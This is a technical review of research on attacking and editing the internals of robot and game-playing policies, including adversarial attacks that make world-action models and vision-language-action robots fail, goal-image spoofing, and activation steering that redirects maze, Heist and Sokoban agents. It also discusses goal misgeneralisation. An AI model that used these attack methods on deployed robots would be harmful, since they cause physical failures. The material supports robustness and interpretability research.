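*BadWAM* (Li, Yang and Wang, 2026) tested whether world-action models (WAMs), which predict future observations together with actions, are harder to fool because they have to keep the two consistent. Its attack on actions needs only query access to the model and recomputes the disturbance each time the robot replans, within a limit of about 8/255. On LIBERO, the attack reduced the success rate of a WAM that outputs actions without generating a future at run time from 96.5% to 43.1%.

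For two other WAMs, which generate a future explicitly, Li and colleagues also report the effects of random noise and of a stronger attack that uses the model's gradients.

| How the WAM works | No attack | Random noise | BadWAM | Attack with gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts future and actions jointly | 98.1% | 71.0% | 61.5% | 49.2% |
| Predicts the future, then derives actions | 98.4% | 75.2% | 66.1% | 52.8% |

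As Li and colleagues stress, noise does less damage than their attack, but noise alone accounts for almost three quarters of the drop in both rows. These two models are fragile in general, unlike OpenVLA, which hardly reacted to noise of about the same size. The benefit of aiming the attack is clearer in the last column.

A second version of the attack subtracts a penalty for changing the predicted future, to make the robot act wrongly while its prediction still looks normal. It did nearly as much damage as the first. In the run that compared the two versions directly, Li and colleagues found that the penalty reduced the average change in the predicted future from 14.01 to 13.04, only about 7%. The action and the prediction can be changed separately, but this attack did so only to a limited extent.

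The failures developed gradually. In one rollout, the attacked robot reached for the right area, then drifted, knocked over nearby objects and failed to grasp the second item it needed. At each replanning step, Li and colleagues measured the difference between the actions the model would choose with and without the disturbance. These differences continued throughout the rollouts, and their running total was substantially larger in failed episodes than in successful ones.

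The failures probably result partly from small errors that accumulate until the task is lost. A robot that has gone off course also sees unfamiliar scenes, where the same disturbance may shift its actions more. Stopping the attack halfway through a rollout would help to separate these explanations. If the robot usually recovered, the failures would depend on continued interference; otherwise, the early shifts would have been enough.

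Li and colleagues did all of this in simulation because they judged it unsafe to search for failure-causing commands on a physical robot. Their prototype was also slow, with a delay per replanning step of about 3 seconds for the smallest search and about 30 seconds for the largest.

### Giving a planner a false goal

LeWorldModel encodes the current camera image and an image of the goal as vectors of 192 numbers, then searches for actions whose predicted final vector is closest to the goal's. This gives an attacker an unusually direct way to target a hidden state. In *Spoofing the Latent State*, Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (2026) altered the goal image so that its vector moved toward that of a different scene, such as one with an object in another place. They needed access to the encoder's weights, but changed the image only once, before the run began.

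With a limit of 8/255, the attack closed 82–97% of the squared distance to the false goal's vector across four tasks, or roughly 58–83% of the unsquared distance.

| Task | Success, true goal | Success, random noise | Success, attacked goal image | Success, openly false goal image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T: push a block into position | 87.0% | 87.7% | 21.3% | 18.3% |
| Two-Room: move an agent to a place | 86.0% | 87.2% | 30.0% | 38.4% |
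| Reacher: move an arm into position | 61.2% | 60.4% | 26.0% | 17.6% |
| Cube: move a cube | 70.0% | 70.8% | 53.2% | 55.6% |

The last column gives the result when the planner received an ordinary picture of the false goal, which is roughly the most that a perfect disguise could achieve. In Push-T the attack came close to that limit. The block ended nearer to the false goal than to the true one in 65% of episodes, so many of these failures were at least partly redirections. This is a lenient test, because it doesn't require the block to reach the false goal.

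Bhosikar and colleagues ran each attacked episode with the same starting state, weights and random seed as its unattacked counterpart, and the planner still received camera images of the true scene. Only the goal's vector differed, so changing it must have caused the extra failures.

In Cube, the attack succeeded on the encoder but largely failed on the task. It closed 97% of the squared distance, yet success fell by only 17 points, compared with 66 in Push-T. In 73% of Cube episodes, the cube was already close enough to its goal at the start, so the planner often had little to do. In the remaining episodes, the planner succeeded only 39% of the time even with the true goal, and 28% under attack. The distance an adversary moves a hidden representation is therefore a poor guide to the damage, unless the task depends on the variable the adversary has falsified.

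Rendering errors can distort tests of such an attack. When Bhosikar and colleagues redrew a Reacher goal without moving the arm, their software drew the floor's checked pattern slightly out of place. This changed the encoder's output more than a real movement of the arm did, and success fell from 56% to below 31%. An experimenter who had used those images as false goals would have wrongly attributed the drop to the attack.

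The encoder's geometry also helps explain why the attack computes a new disturbance for each image. In Push-T, capturing 90% of the encoder's response to a change in the block's position took 52 of about 101 active dimensions, and the direction of the response changed as the block moved. The cosine similarity between the predicted and actual directions was above 0.9 for small shifts but fell to 0.28 for a shift of 32 pixels. Because no single direction corresponded to moving the block in every scene, it would also be difficult to shift the block's represented position in every scene with a fixed steering vector in this encoder.

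## Editing activations to redirect a competent policy

LeWorldModel's encoder spread an object's position over dozens of directions that changed from scene to scene. Other networks store such information in ways that are much easier to edit. In one network that learned to find cheese in mazes, changing just one of 32,768 activations is often enough to send the agent to a different part of the maze. The agent can still navigate after the edit.

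The edit may have changed what the agent pursues, or it may only have changed where the network represents the cheese, so that the agent still pursues the same thing but with false information about its location. In the second case, the edit would be a more convenient version of the fake ball that Huang and colleagues' attack added to Pong.

All the policies below learned by reinforcement learning, except the VLAs at the end, which learned by imitation.

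### The maze agent

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network that other researchers had trained to reach a piece of cheese in randomly generated mazes. The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, and it chooses each move based on a 64 × 64 image of the maze. During training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 area in the top-right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes walks to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, because the agent remains competent but pursues something that only coincided with reward during training.

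The team examined about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner separate at a point they call the decision square. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes. A statistical model that used three distances predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4%. One of these, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, helped predict the outcome even after the model accounted for the number of steps. Straight-line distance would not affect an agent that responded only to travel time, so this agent seems to respond partly to how close the cheese looks.

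A convolutional layer produces a stack of grids called channels, each of which responds to some pattern at each position in the image. A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels of 16 × 16 activations. The team moved the cheese around, inspected the channels by eye, and found 11 whose activations moved with it.

If these channels carry only the cheese's position, replacing their activations with those from another maze should not affect the agent's behavior when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Across 200 mazes, the replacement changed the agent's most likely move at the decision square in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place and in 40% when it was somewhere else. The channels therefore carry mainly the cheese's position, but also some other information. A second test, averaged over every open square of 30 mazes, showed a smaller difference. Action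 probabilities changed by 0.88% when the cheese was in the same place and by 1.26% when it was in a random place. For 11 other channels chosen at random, the changes were 0.60% and 0.54%.

To redirect the agent, the team set one activation in channel 55 to +5.5, at the grid position that corresponds to a chosen square. The agent often walked to that area and ignored the real cheese. In other mazes it ignored the edit, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese. The team measured how far the agent followed with the normalised path probability

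P = [π(a₀|s₀) · π(a₁|s₁) · … · π(a_{t−1}|s_{t−1})]^{1/t}

where a₀, …, a_{t−1} are the t moves on the direct route to the target and π(a|s) is the probability that the agent makes move a at square s. P is thus the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct moves. In 13 × 13 mazes without cheese, P averaged 0.647 over all target squares when the team edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must also track cheese in ways that the team had not found.

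These figures look more impressive than they are because they are per step. An agent that made each correct move with a probability of 0.695 would have less than a 3% chance of completing a ten-step route without a mistake. The actual arrival rate is hard to infer, because the agent could still arrive after a detour and the average combines easy and hard targets. The hardest targets were far from the path between the agent's starting point and the top-right corner, but the edit made the agent more likely to reach even those.

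Mini and colleagues also built steering vectors from differences in activations. Their "cheese vector" is the layer's activations with cheese in the maze minus its activations in the same maze without cheese. In 100 mazes, subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to turn toward the cheese at the decision square, but adding it had no effect. Their "top-right vector" is the activations with a path opened to the extreme top-right corner minus the activations for the original maze. Adding this vector drew the agent toward the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away. Subtracting the cheese vector and adding the top-right vector at the same time produced both effects.

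### A new goal or a false percept?

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network contains "retargetable goal representations". Most of their results also fit a more modest interpretation, in which the edits make the network represent an extra piece of cheese or stop representing one.

Subtracting the cheese vector often produced the same behaviour as removing the cheese from the image, though not in every maze. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. This suggests that subtracting the vector hides cheese in a particular place, since reducing the agent's interest in cheese ought to work wherever the cheese is. It would also explain why adding the vector did nothing, as the agent could already see the cheese.

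The hand edits look like fake cheese for similar reasons. The agent sometimes ignored them, as it does real cheese, and they influenced it less than real cheese does.

Which reading is correct may not matter to someone who wants the agent to walk to a chosen square, but it limits what else they can make the agent do. If they can only change where the agent represents the cheese as being, they can send it wherever it would go for cheese, but they cannot make it avoid cheese it has detected or look for another object.

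The top-right vector is better evidence for a goal, because no object marks the corner. Mini and colleagues suggest that the network tracks how much priority to give the corner and that the vector raises this priority. But they made the vector by opening a path, so it may instead represent an open path that isn't there. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, could test this by predicting the maze's layout from later layers. If the vector changed the agent's route while the probe still predicted the true layout, the false-path explanation would become much less plausible.

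### One offset for a whole layer

In Heist, a game from the same collection as the maze, the agent has to collect a blue, a green and a red key in that order, opening a lock with each, before it can reach a gem. An experiment described on an online forum used a small network with five convolutional layers that had mastered this game. The experimenters put the agent in a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one object in each arm, so it could go straight to any of them. It collected the blue key first 93% of the time.

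They then added the same number to every activation in one layer. In the notation used so far, v is a vector of ones and α is the offset. In a late convolutional layer, an offset of +4.8 made the agent go for the green key 94% of the time, and −5.8 made it go for the red key 52% of the time. In an earlier layer, an offset of just +0.30 made it go for the red key 75% of the time. The gem was hardest to select from the late layer, where the agent went for it 3% of the time, and easiest from the first layer, where it did so 50% of the time. The agent still navigated well, although it more often collected nothing at the largest offsets.

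This may work because a positive offset makes the late layer resemble its state later in the game, when the agent already has the blue key and should look for the green one. In normal play, the layer's activations are strongly negative in parts of the maze the agent has yet to visit, and they rise toward zero as it collects each object. In one channel, the average rose from −12.6 to −0.8 over a game. If so, the offset gives the agent a false percept of its progress without changing its preference for the usual order. But this does not explain why a negative offset in the same layer led to the red key.

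A more local edit gave cleaner results. When the experimenters set the activations to zero in three of the four arms, the agent went into the fourth every time. It still avoided the edited arms after they shuffled the objects, so the edit acts on places, not kinds of object. Zero is also within the normal range of these activations, which makes this edit less likely than a large offset to depend on off-distribution behaviour.

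The experimenters found the useful offsets by trying many values, and could not easily predict which value would select which object. That search is simple to repeat in a simulator but much harder on a deployed machine. Most of the results also come from one saved version of one network, so it is unclear how many other agents would respond to such crude edits.

### Edited plans in Sokoban

Editing a plan is a better test of whether an intervention can change something other than a percept, because a plan is not visible in the image as cheese and keys are. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent's recurrent network kept 32 numbers per layer for each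 square of the board.

The team trained linear probes on those 32 numbers. One predicted whether the agent would later push a box off the square, and in which direction. The other predicted whether the agent would step onto the square, and from which side. Both did far better than probes trained on the board, so the activations held information about future moves that a simple classifier could not extract from the current position.

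Each probe contains one vector for each possible answer (up, down, left, right or never). The team built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the "never" vector at squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the puzzle by the long route. As a control, they used random vectors of similar length.

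| Layer edited | Agent takes the long route: probe vectors | Agent takes the long route: random vectors | Box takes the long route: probe vectors | Box takes the long route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This counts as redirection, but only of the route. The agent was still trying to put every box on a target.

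The random vectors did surprisingly well. Their results varied so much that, for the agent's route at layer 3, at least one of the five must have worked in more than 60% of levels. A vector may only need to make the short route unattractive, because the long route is then the only one left.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found a similar agent's plan without probes. Individual channels in its network represent directions, so a high activation at a square in a "right" channel means the agent will push a box right from there. The network builds paths by extending them forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it.

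This mechanism makes it plausible that part of Bush and colleagues' edit works by changing what the agent perceives. Adding the "never" vector to a square may have about the same effect as building a wall there. But the directional vector doesn't correspond to anything on the board. The team added it only at the start of the long route, and the agent worked out the rest of the route itself. In their examples, the probes also showed a new plan along the long route after the edit.

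Taufeeque and colleagues also checked that the agent relies on these channels in normal play. Erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from the previous step lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. They then edited various channels in 10,000 game situations to make the agent take a different action, which they chose.

| What the edited activations represent | Agent took the chosen action |
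|---|---|
| The next move, copied to every square | 99.7% |
| The next move, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Future movement of boxes | 86.3% |
| Future movement of boxes, edited with a probe vector | 82.5% |
| Future movement of the agent | 53.2% |
| Future movement of the agent, edited with a probe vector | 20.7% |

The most reliable edits are the least informative about planning. Writing to a channel that holds only the next move is close to choosing the move for the agent, so a high success rate does not by itself show that an edit has changed a goal or a plan. A low success rate does not rule this out either. The rate for the agent's own movement is low partly because those channels matter only when the agent is not pushing a box.

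### Probes that failed to steer

A similar attempt failed in Craftax, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft in which the agent gathers materials, makes tools and fights. In this experiment, described on a forum, a researcher trained linear probes on a transformer agent with about 5 million parameters to predict the agent's next achievement, the next item it would gather or make, and the next square it would interact with. The probes were accurate, but so were probes trained on the raw observation, because the agent's surroundings and inventory usually make the next sensible step obvious. Adding the probes' vectors to the activations did not make the agent pursue other goals.

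A vector can steer an agent even if its probe does not outperform one trained on the observation. Editing the position of the cheese worked, although that position is obvious from an image of the maze. When an edit based on an accurate probe fails, the network probably does not use that information to choose its actions, at least in the form that the probe reads. The edit therefore still has to be tested, even when the probe is accurate.

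Changing the weights worked much better. The researcher trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps on new rewards, such as a reward only for killing cows or only for placing stone on water. They then copied the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Copying between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough for the original agent to match the retrained copy's score on the new reward. When the researcher copied in the weights for two rewards at once, the agent usually pursued both.

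This could mean that the agent has a component that evaluates goals, but the researcher favours the simpler explanation that retraining strengthened reflexes the agent already had, such as attacking a nearby cow. If so, an intervener could choose among behaviours the agent has already learned, but could not give it an arbitrary new aim. The method also requires a new round of training for each target, so it takes far more computation than a steering vector.

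### Units that set off movements

Someone editing activations may want to change how a policy moves while leaving the destination to a human operator. In *Human-AI Shared Control via Policy Dissection* (2022), Li, Peng and colleagues drew on the finding that electrical stimulation at different places in a monkey's motor cortex produces different movements. They looked for units with a similar effect in policies that control simulated cars and robots.

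The method runs the trained policy for five episodes and records the activity of every unit alongside measurements of the movement, such as speed or rate of turning. It then cuts each recording into short overlapping windows and computes how strong each frequency is in each window. For each measurement, it selects the unit whose frequency pattern is closest to the measurement's. For example, if the car's speed rises and falls every two seconds, a unit that does the same is a good candidate for controlling it.

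To find out whether a positive or negative value should increase the measurement, the method compares the timing of the two signals at their main frequency. If p is the average phase difference, it computes

ρ = 1 − 2|p|/π

which is 1 when the signals rise and fall together and −1 when one rises as the other falls. The operator then overwrites the unit's output with v = cρ for as long as the manoeuvre should last. People usually choose the scale c by trial and error, although an automatic controller can also set it. Complicated movements need several units. To make Cassie, a simulated two-legged robot, do a backflip, the team activated units for height, pitch and knee force. Its policy had learned only to move forward.

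The driving test used policies trained with PPO or soft actor-critic (SAC), two standard algorithms, on 50 maps with an average of two other cars. The 20 test maps had an average of six cars, as well as traffic cones and broken-down vehicles. Human drivers watched and intervened when necessary by taking over the steering and throttle or by pressing keys that activated the selected units. Each collision added 1 to an episode's safety cost.

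| Who or what controlled the car | Success rate | Safety cost per episode | Steps with human input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 95% | 0.47 | 405.6 |
| PPO policy alone | 75% | 3.37 | none |
| PPO policy, human takes the controls | 92% | 0.32 | 30.6 |
| PPO policy, human activates units | 95% | 0.05 | 2.6 |
| SAC policy alone | 75% | 5.75 | none |
| SAC policy, human takes the controls | 90% | 0.42 | 26.5 |
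| SAC policy, human activates units | 95% | 0.80 | 2.9 |

Taking over the controls improved safety nearly as much as activating units did, so much of the gain comes from having a person watch the road. Activating units lowered the cost for PPO and raised it for SAC relative to taking over, but with only five human participants neither difference means much. The reduction in human effort is clearer, though the way effort was counted exaggerates it. A driver who takes over has to steer throughout the manoeuvre, while a driver who activates a unit presses a key at the start. Even so, people controlled the car about as well by activating units as by steering, which is impressive for a policy not designed to accept commands.

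The percept reading also applies here, because the driving policy receives the car's speed as an input. A unit that tracks speed could therefore encode the measured speed rather than a throttle command. In both cases the unit represents movement, and the person editing it supplies the goal. Setting the unit to a high value should make a competent policy slow down if the unit encodes measured speed, but accelerate if it encodes a throttle command. Counting how often the sign of ρ correctly predicts the result would help distinguish the two.

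The results for walking robots suggest that the rest of the policy keeps working during an intervention. Li and colleagues tested a four-legged robot that could sense its own body but not its surroundings. On ground with obstacles, it covered a distance of 6.6 alone and 16.9 when a person steered it by activating units. A robot that could see and had trained on the obstacles covered 18.6. The team also found a turning unit in a policy that already accepted turning commands. Controlling the robot's heading through this unit was about as precise as using the command input. That policy had learned to follow a target turning rate, so the unit may simply carry the command. If so, it would be the closest thing to an explicit goal in any of these controllers.

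### Speed and height in robot arms

VLAs build on models that have learned from text, so an intervener can look for units associated with words. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, used the fact that part of each transformer layer computes a weighted sum

FFN(x) = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) wᵢ

where each wᵢ is a fixed vector and the activation fᵢ(x) determines how much of it to add. The model's output layer can convert any wᵢ into scores for the words and action codes in its vocabulary. If the highest-scoring words for a vector include "slow" and its synonyms, the team labels it a "slow" vector. To steer the robot, they select a group of such vectors and replace their activations with a constant α.

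In simulation tests of OpenVLA on ten household tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, "fast" groups moved the end of the arm 27.7% further on average than "slow" groups. Effect sizes ranged from about zero to very large across settings. Groups related to "up" had almost no effect in early layers and a much larger effect in late layers. Larger movements alone do not show that the robot stayed competent, since a flailing arm also moves a lot.

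The team also used a physical robot arm controlled by π0-FAST. They first trained the policy on demonstrations that varied in height or speed, without mentioning the variation in the instructions. In ten runs of a task in which the arm lifted a toy penguin into a basket, the "low" group produced the lowest movements, but the "high" group had little effect. In the speed test, "slow" shortened the planned movements and "fast" barely changed them. Only the unsteered actions reached the motors in that test, so it shows that the policy planned smaller steps, but not how the arm would behave if it carried them out in a closed loop. Being able to lower the arm but not raise it falls short of controllability in the formal sense, which *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* measures for features specified in advance.

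Adding the word "slow" to the instruction had a weaker effect than the edit, whereas in the maze, real cheese worked better than edited activations. The robot result counts against the view that the edit merely fakes an instruction, since an edit that only imitated the word should have had roughly the same effect as adding it. It isn't conclusive, because the robot's training had given it no reason to connect words in the instruction with height or speed.

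The labels may be less reliable than they look. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) warns that tools developed for language models, when applied to VLAs, can produce plausible numbers that no longer mean the same thing. Häon and colleagues acknowledge that one group can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and that a vector's meaning can change between models and tasks. Randomly chosen vectors had almost no effect on the physical robot's policy, so the choice of vectors mattered, even if a word like "slow" describes them only loosely.

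## Editing activations to make a policy fail

Häon and colleagues' robot results suggest that adding a random vector is usually an inefficient way to make a policy fail, because most changes to a hidden representation barely affect the action. The measurements below all come from policies trained by imitation.

### Chosen directions and random ones

Suppose a policy's final hidden layer has 64 units and feeds two action outputs, such as steering and throttle, through a linear map:

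a = Wh + b

W has two rows of 64 weights. Adding a vector δ to h changes the action by Wδ, which is zero whenever δ is perpendicular to both rows. The two rows span at most two dimensions, so the edits that leave both outputs unchanged form a subspace of at least 62 dimensions.

A random vector spreads its squared length evenly over all 64 dimensions on average, so only 2/64 of it, about 3%, lies in the two dimensions that affect the action. The size of the effect depends on length, and the square root of 2/64 is about 0.18. If both outputs are equally sensitive, a vector chosen to lie entirely within those two dimensions therefore has about 5.7 times the effect of a typical random vector of the same length. If one output is more sensitive, an attacker can gain more by targeting it.

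The advantage grows with the layer's width. For 1,024 units and seven outputs, the ratio would be about 12. In earlier layers the calculation is only approximate, because the nonlinear functions that follow make the harmless directions vary between inputs. A large enough change in almost any direction may then have some effect.

### What the closed loop does to a small error

Let e(t) be a robot's distance from its intended path at step t, and suppose an intervention adds 0.1 to it at every step:

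e(t+1) = a·e(t) + 0.1, starting from e = 0

Here a is the fixed factor that multiplies the existing error at each step. If a = 0.9, the policy removes a tenth of the error per step, and the error settles at 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1, where the correction cancels the 0.1 being added. If a = 1.05, the error grows by 5% per step even without further interference. With 0.1 still added at each step, an error that starts at zero reaches 0.1 × (1.05⁵⁰ − 1)/0.05, or about 21, after 50 steps.

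Noise that changes at every step does less damage because its errors partly cancel. If each step randomly added +0.1 or −0.1, the typical error would be about 0.23 in the first case and 3.6 after 50 steps in the second. A fixed steering vector has an advantage over noise both because it is aimed and because it can push the same way at every step.

The timing of the intervention also matters. With a = 1.05, adding 0.1 during only the first ten steps leaves an error of about 8.9 at step 50, while adding it during only the last ten leaves 1.3. With a = 0.9, the early intervention leaves an error of 0.01 and the late one 0.65. A real policy probably has no single value of a. An imitator may correct small deviations from the demonstrated path but amplify large ones, which would fit the accumulating drift under BadWAM.

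Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, tested how the timing of activation edits affects GR00T N1.5, a vision-language-action model (VLA). They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation vector as a sum of a few learned features, and deleted some of those features while the robot worked. Deleting them throughout the run lowered the success rate from 100% to 69.5%, and deleting them only in the early part lowered it to 70.3%. Deleting them only in the middle or late part lowered it less, to 86.2% and 86.4% respectively.

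This pattern could come from errors that grow over time or from a policy that decides early which object to pick up. Not every model is most sensitive early on. In π0.5, steering did the most harm while the arm was carrying an object.

### Changes to single activations

Changing a single activation can make a robot fail, but only if the activation is carefully chosen and the change is large. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FlipVLA*, tested this on OpenVLA-OFT. They changed one activation at a time by +32 or −32 at the inputs to four blocks of the policy's language model. Each input has about 600 tokens with 4,096 numbers each, or roughly 2.5 million activations. The largest effects they show were in the earlier blocks.

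The next test changed one position per block, in a token that carries image information, by varying amounts. Each setting was run from the same 200 starting scenes, with the change applied at every prediction. Small changes left the success rate near its normal level. Large changes in the early blocks substantially altered the robot's actions and lowered its success rate, while the deeper blocks were less sensitive.

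A search found these positions, so the typical activation is probably much less sensitive. Depth may matter partly because a change to an image token has to spread to the tokens that produce the action, and a change near the end of the network has few layers left to spread through.

Zhao and colleagues also zeroed 4,096 channels, one at a time, in the projector, which passes image features to the language model. The predicted actions changed by about 0.001 or less on average, far below the 0.05 that the team treats as a sign of possible damage. The remaining channels presumably carry much of the same information.

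This test compared predictions on fixed inputs, so it did not show how errors accumulate in a closed loop. In the example above, a constant error of 0.001 per step would settle at 0.01 with a = 0.9, but would reach about 0.2 after 50 steps with a = 1.05. A change that looks negligible in one prediction is probably harmless, but only rollouts can confirm it.

### Noise blended into a whole vector

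*CLAW* (Ayalew, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) measured how a policy's performance declines as noise replaces its hidden representation. The policy learned from videos to collect wood in Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game. It turns each image into a vector z of 32 numbers, called a latent action. The system then finds the most similar vector in a stored collection and carries out the game command paired with it.

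At each step, the team replaced z with

(1 − k)z + kε

where ε is a vector of 32 random numbers from a standard normal distribution. They ran 200 episodes at each of several values of k between 0 and 1. The amount of wood, the success rate and the return all fell smoothly, and at k = 1 they were close to those of random play. In the team's main evaluation, without noise, the policy found wood in 86% of episodes and collected 4.46 pieces on average, compared with 25% and 0.28 for a random agent.

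There is more noise than a reader might guess from k, because the vector z always has length 1, while ε has a length of about √32, or 5.7. The signal and the noise are therefore equally long at k = 0.15, and at k = 0.5 the noise is 5.7 times as long.

Small values of k may do little harm for the same reason that random vectors do little in the 64-unit example. Although ε is long, its component along any one direction is typically only about 1, so the right stored vector often remains the closest. The lookup also removes some errors, because a slightly displaced vector often leads to the same command.

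Ayalew and colleagues conclude that information about actions is spread throughout the latent space rather than concentrated at isolated points. The smooth curve is weak evidence for this, because an average over 200 episodes can decline smoothly even if individual decisions change abruptly. They did not compare adding noise with moving z in a chosen direction. Moving each z toward the stored vector for a wrong command would presumably do the same damage with a much smaller change.

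### Activations copied from another task

Grant and her co-authors replaced the activations of whole layers rather than disturbing them. In the first version of their study, they ran more than 25,000 rollouts on three models and reported that transferring activations between tasks succeeded in 0% of more than 528 pairs. The current version covers more than 420,000 rollouts on six models and describes what the robots did when the transfers failed.

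The team recorded a policy's activations during a successful run of one task and copied them, step by step, into a run with a different scene and instruction. In π0.5, they overwrote the activations in the last two of the 18 layers that produce actions, for all 50 actions in the plan.

The last column indicates which task the robot was following. It gives the share of comparisons in which the direction of the robot's actions was closer to normal runs of the recorded task than to normal runs of the other task, leaving out near-ties.

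| Model | Runs | Completed the instructed task | Closer to the recorded task |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 2.6% | 99.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 5.0% | 96.4% |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 0.0% | 99.8% |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 0.0% | 52.1% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 0.0% | 57.0% |

The procedure did not change the actions of the sixth model, ACT, so that result is uninformative. The other five models almost always failed at the instructed task. π0.5 clearly followed the recorded task instead, while the behaviour of SmolVLA and GR00T was about equally likely to resemble either task.

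The figures for some models also depend heavily on the measure. Including near-ties lowers OpenVLA-OFT's share to 77.9%. Counting ties and comparing the velocity of the robot's hand instead gives shares of 52.8% for X-VLA and 6.7% for GR00T.

Substituting a random vector of the same length as the recorded one also made π0.5 fail. Success fell from 95% to 30% in one group of tasks and from 92% to 0% in another, but the robot's actions resembled the recorded task no more often than chance. When all of a layer's activations are replaced, the content of the replacement has little effect on whether the policy fails, but it does affect what the robot does instead.

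The same contrast appeared on a physical robot arm controlled by π0.5. When activations were copied from one task to another, the arm carried out the task they came from in 26 of 26 runs in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. With random vectors, the arm moved incoherently and carried out that task in 0 of 25 and 1 of 23 runs.

### Redirection or replay

Grant and colleagues then moved the object used in the recorded task by 10–15 cm. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the object's old position and closed its gripper. If another block was there, the arm picked it up. This is replay rather than redirection, because the robot made the recorded movements whether or not they suited the scene.

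The experiment cannot support the team's conclusion that π0.5 has learned movements tied to fixed coordinates, because the copied activations came from the last layers and left almost nothing for the current scene to influence. Even a policy that tracked objects perfectly would repeat its old movements if someone overwrote the activations in its final layers with old ones. Without the copied activations, π0.5 did reach for the displaced object.

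Better evidence that π0.5 depends on object positions comes from a separate benchmark that moves the objects, where its success rate fell from 92–98% to 8–38%.

Leftover random noise in the actions may also have caused some of the simulated failures. π0.5 begins each plan with random numbers and refines them into actions. Overwriting the last layers sets the refinements in advance, so they no longer remove the particular random numbers that the new plan started with. In two tests, this left errors of 2.18 and 3.73 in an action whose length was 1.03. The team avoided the problem on the physical arm by reusing the original random numbers, but did not do so in the main simulations.

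### Three mechanisms of failure

An edit can make a policy fail in at least three ways.

- **The activations leave the training distribution.** The output of later layers may then be useless even if all the necessary information is still present.
- **The edit erases needed information.** The policy may still produce ordinary movements, but they no longer depend on something they should depend on, such as the position of a cup.
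- **The edit writes a plausible but wrong value.** The policy works normally with false information and reaches competently for a place where there is no cup.

Neither success rate nor distance from normal activations is enough to distinguish these mechanisms. Grant and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to π0.5's activations on six tasks, then measured distances from it, scaled by the usual spread in each direction. In one layer, the average distance was 18.0 for ordinary activations and 46.9 for those copied from four other tasks. The random vectors were at least as far away but did not make the robot follow the recorded task.

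Whether an activation counts as off-distribution also depends on the reference data. All the copied activations had occurred naturally in successful runs, but they were unusual in the scenes they were copied into. Including the source tasks in the reference data reduced the average distance of the copied activations to 32.9, compared with 20.0 for ordinary ones.

Conversely, activations can be extremely unusual and do no harm. In the 64-unit example, a change of any size within the 62 unused dimensions does not affect the action. Unusual values cause trouble only if a later part of the network responds to them.

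### Tests that tell them apart

Each mechanism predicts a different result when the experimenter makes one further change.

| Mechanism | Further change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Activations leave the training distribution | In place of the edit, add an equally unusual vector that leaves the needed information intact | The policy still fails |
| Needed information is erased | Restore only that information | The policy succeeds again |
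| A plausible wrong value is written | Write a different wrong value, or change the world to match the value | The robot pursues the new value, or succeeds in the changed world |

To test the first mechanism, the experimenter should add a vector to the original activation, perpendicular to the directions that carry the information the policy needs. Random replacement is unsuitable because it also erases the original activation. A linear probe can check whether the information is still readable, but the Craftax agent showed that this doesn't establish whether the policy uses it.

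When an edit averages activations, the cause of a failure is similarly ambiguous. When Grant and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to rebuild each of π0.5's 50 action vectors separately, the success rate was 81%, compared with 90% without the edit. When they rebuilt only the average of the 50 and wrote it to every position, the success rate fell to 3%. The policy may have failed because the average lacks the information that distinguishes the beginning of a plan from its end, or because 50 identical vectors are unlike anything in training. The same averaging had almost no effect in SmolVLA.

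The restoration test worked well in a case where the cause of failure was known. Grant and colleagues replaced π0.5's instruction with meaningless filler of the same length in scenes with several possible goals, then edited the activations of the part of the network that reads the instruction.

| Edit | Runs that completed the chosen task |
|---|---|
| Real instruction, no edit | 139 of 150 |
| Filler, no edit | 12 of 150 |
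| Filler, activations copied from runs with the real instruction | 137 of 150 |
| Filler, one chosen direction added | 113 of 150 |
| Filler, random direction of the same length added | 6 of 150 |
| Filler, edit taken from another task | 2 of 150 |

A single direction restored most of the lost performance, while a random direction of the same length did not. A generally disrupted network would be unlikely to recover this way, so the missing instruction must have been the main problem.

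To show that an edit has given a policy a wrong value, an experimenter has to change the value and check that the robot's behaviour follows it. The copied activations pass a version of this test on the physical arm, which usually completed the recorded task when the objects were in their recorded places. But replaying a list of motor commands would pass too. A stricter test would write a false object position into an earlier layer and start the arm from several places. If the arm took a different path each time but always reached the false position, the later layers would be using the value to control the movement.

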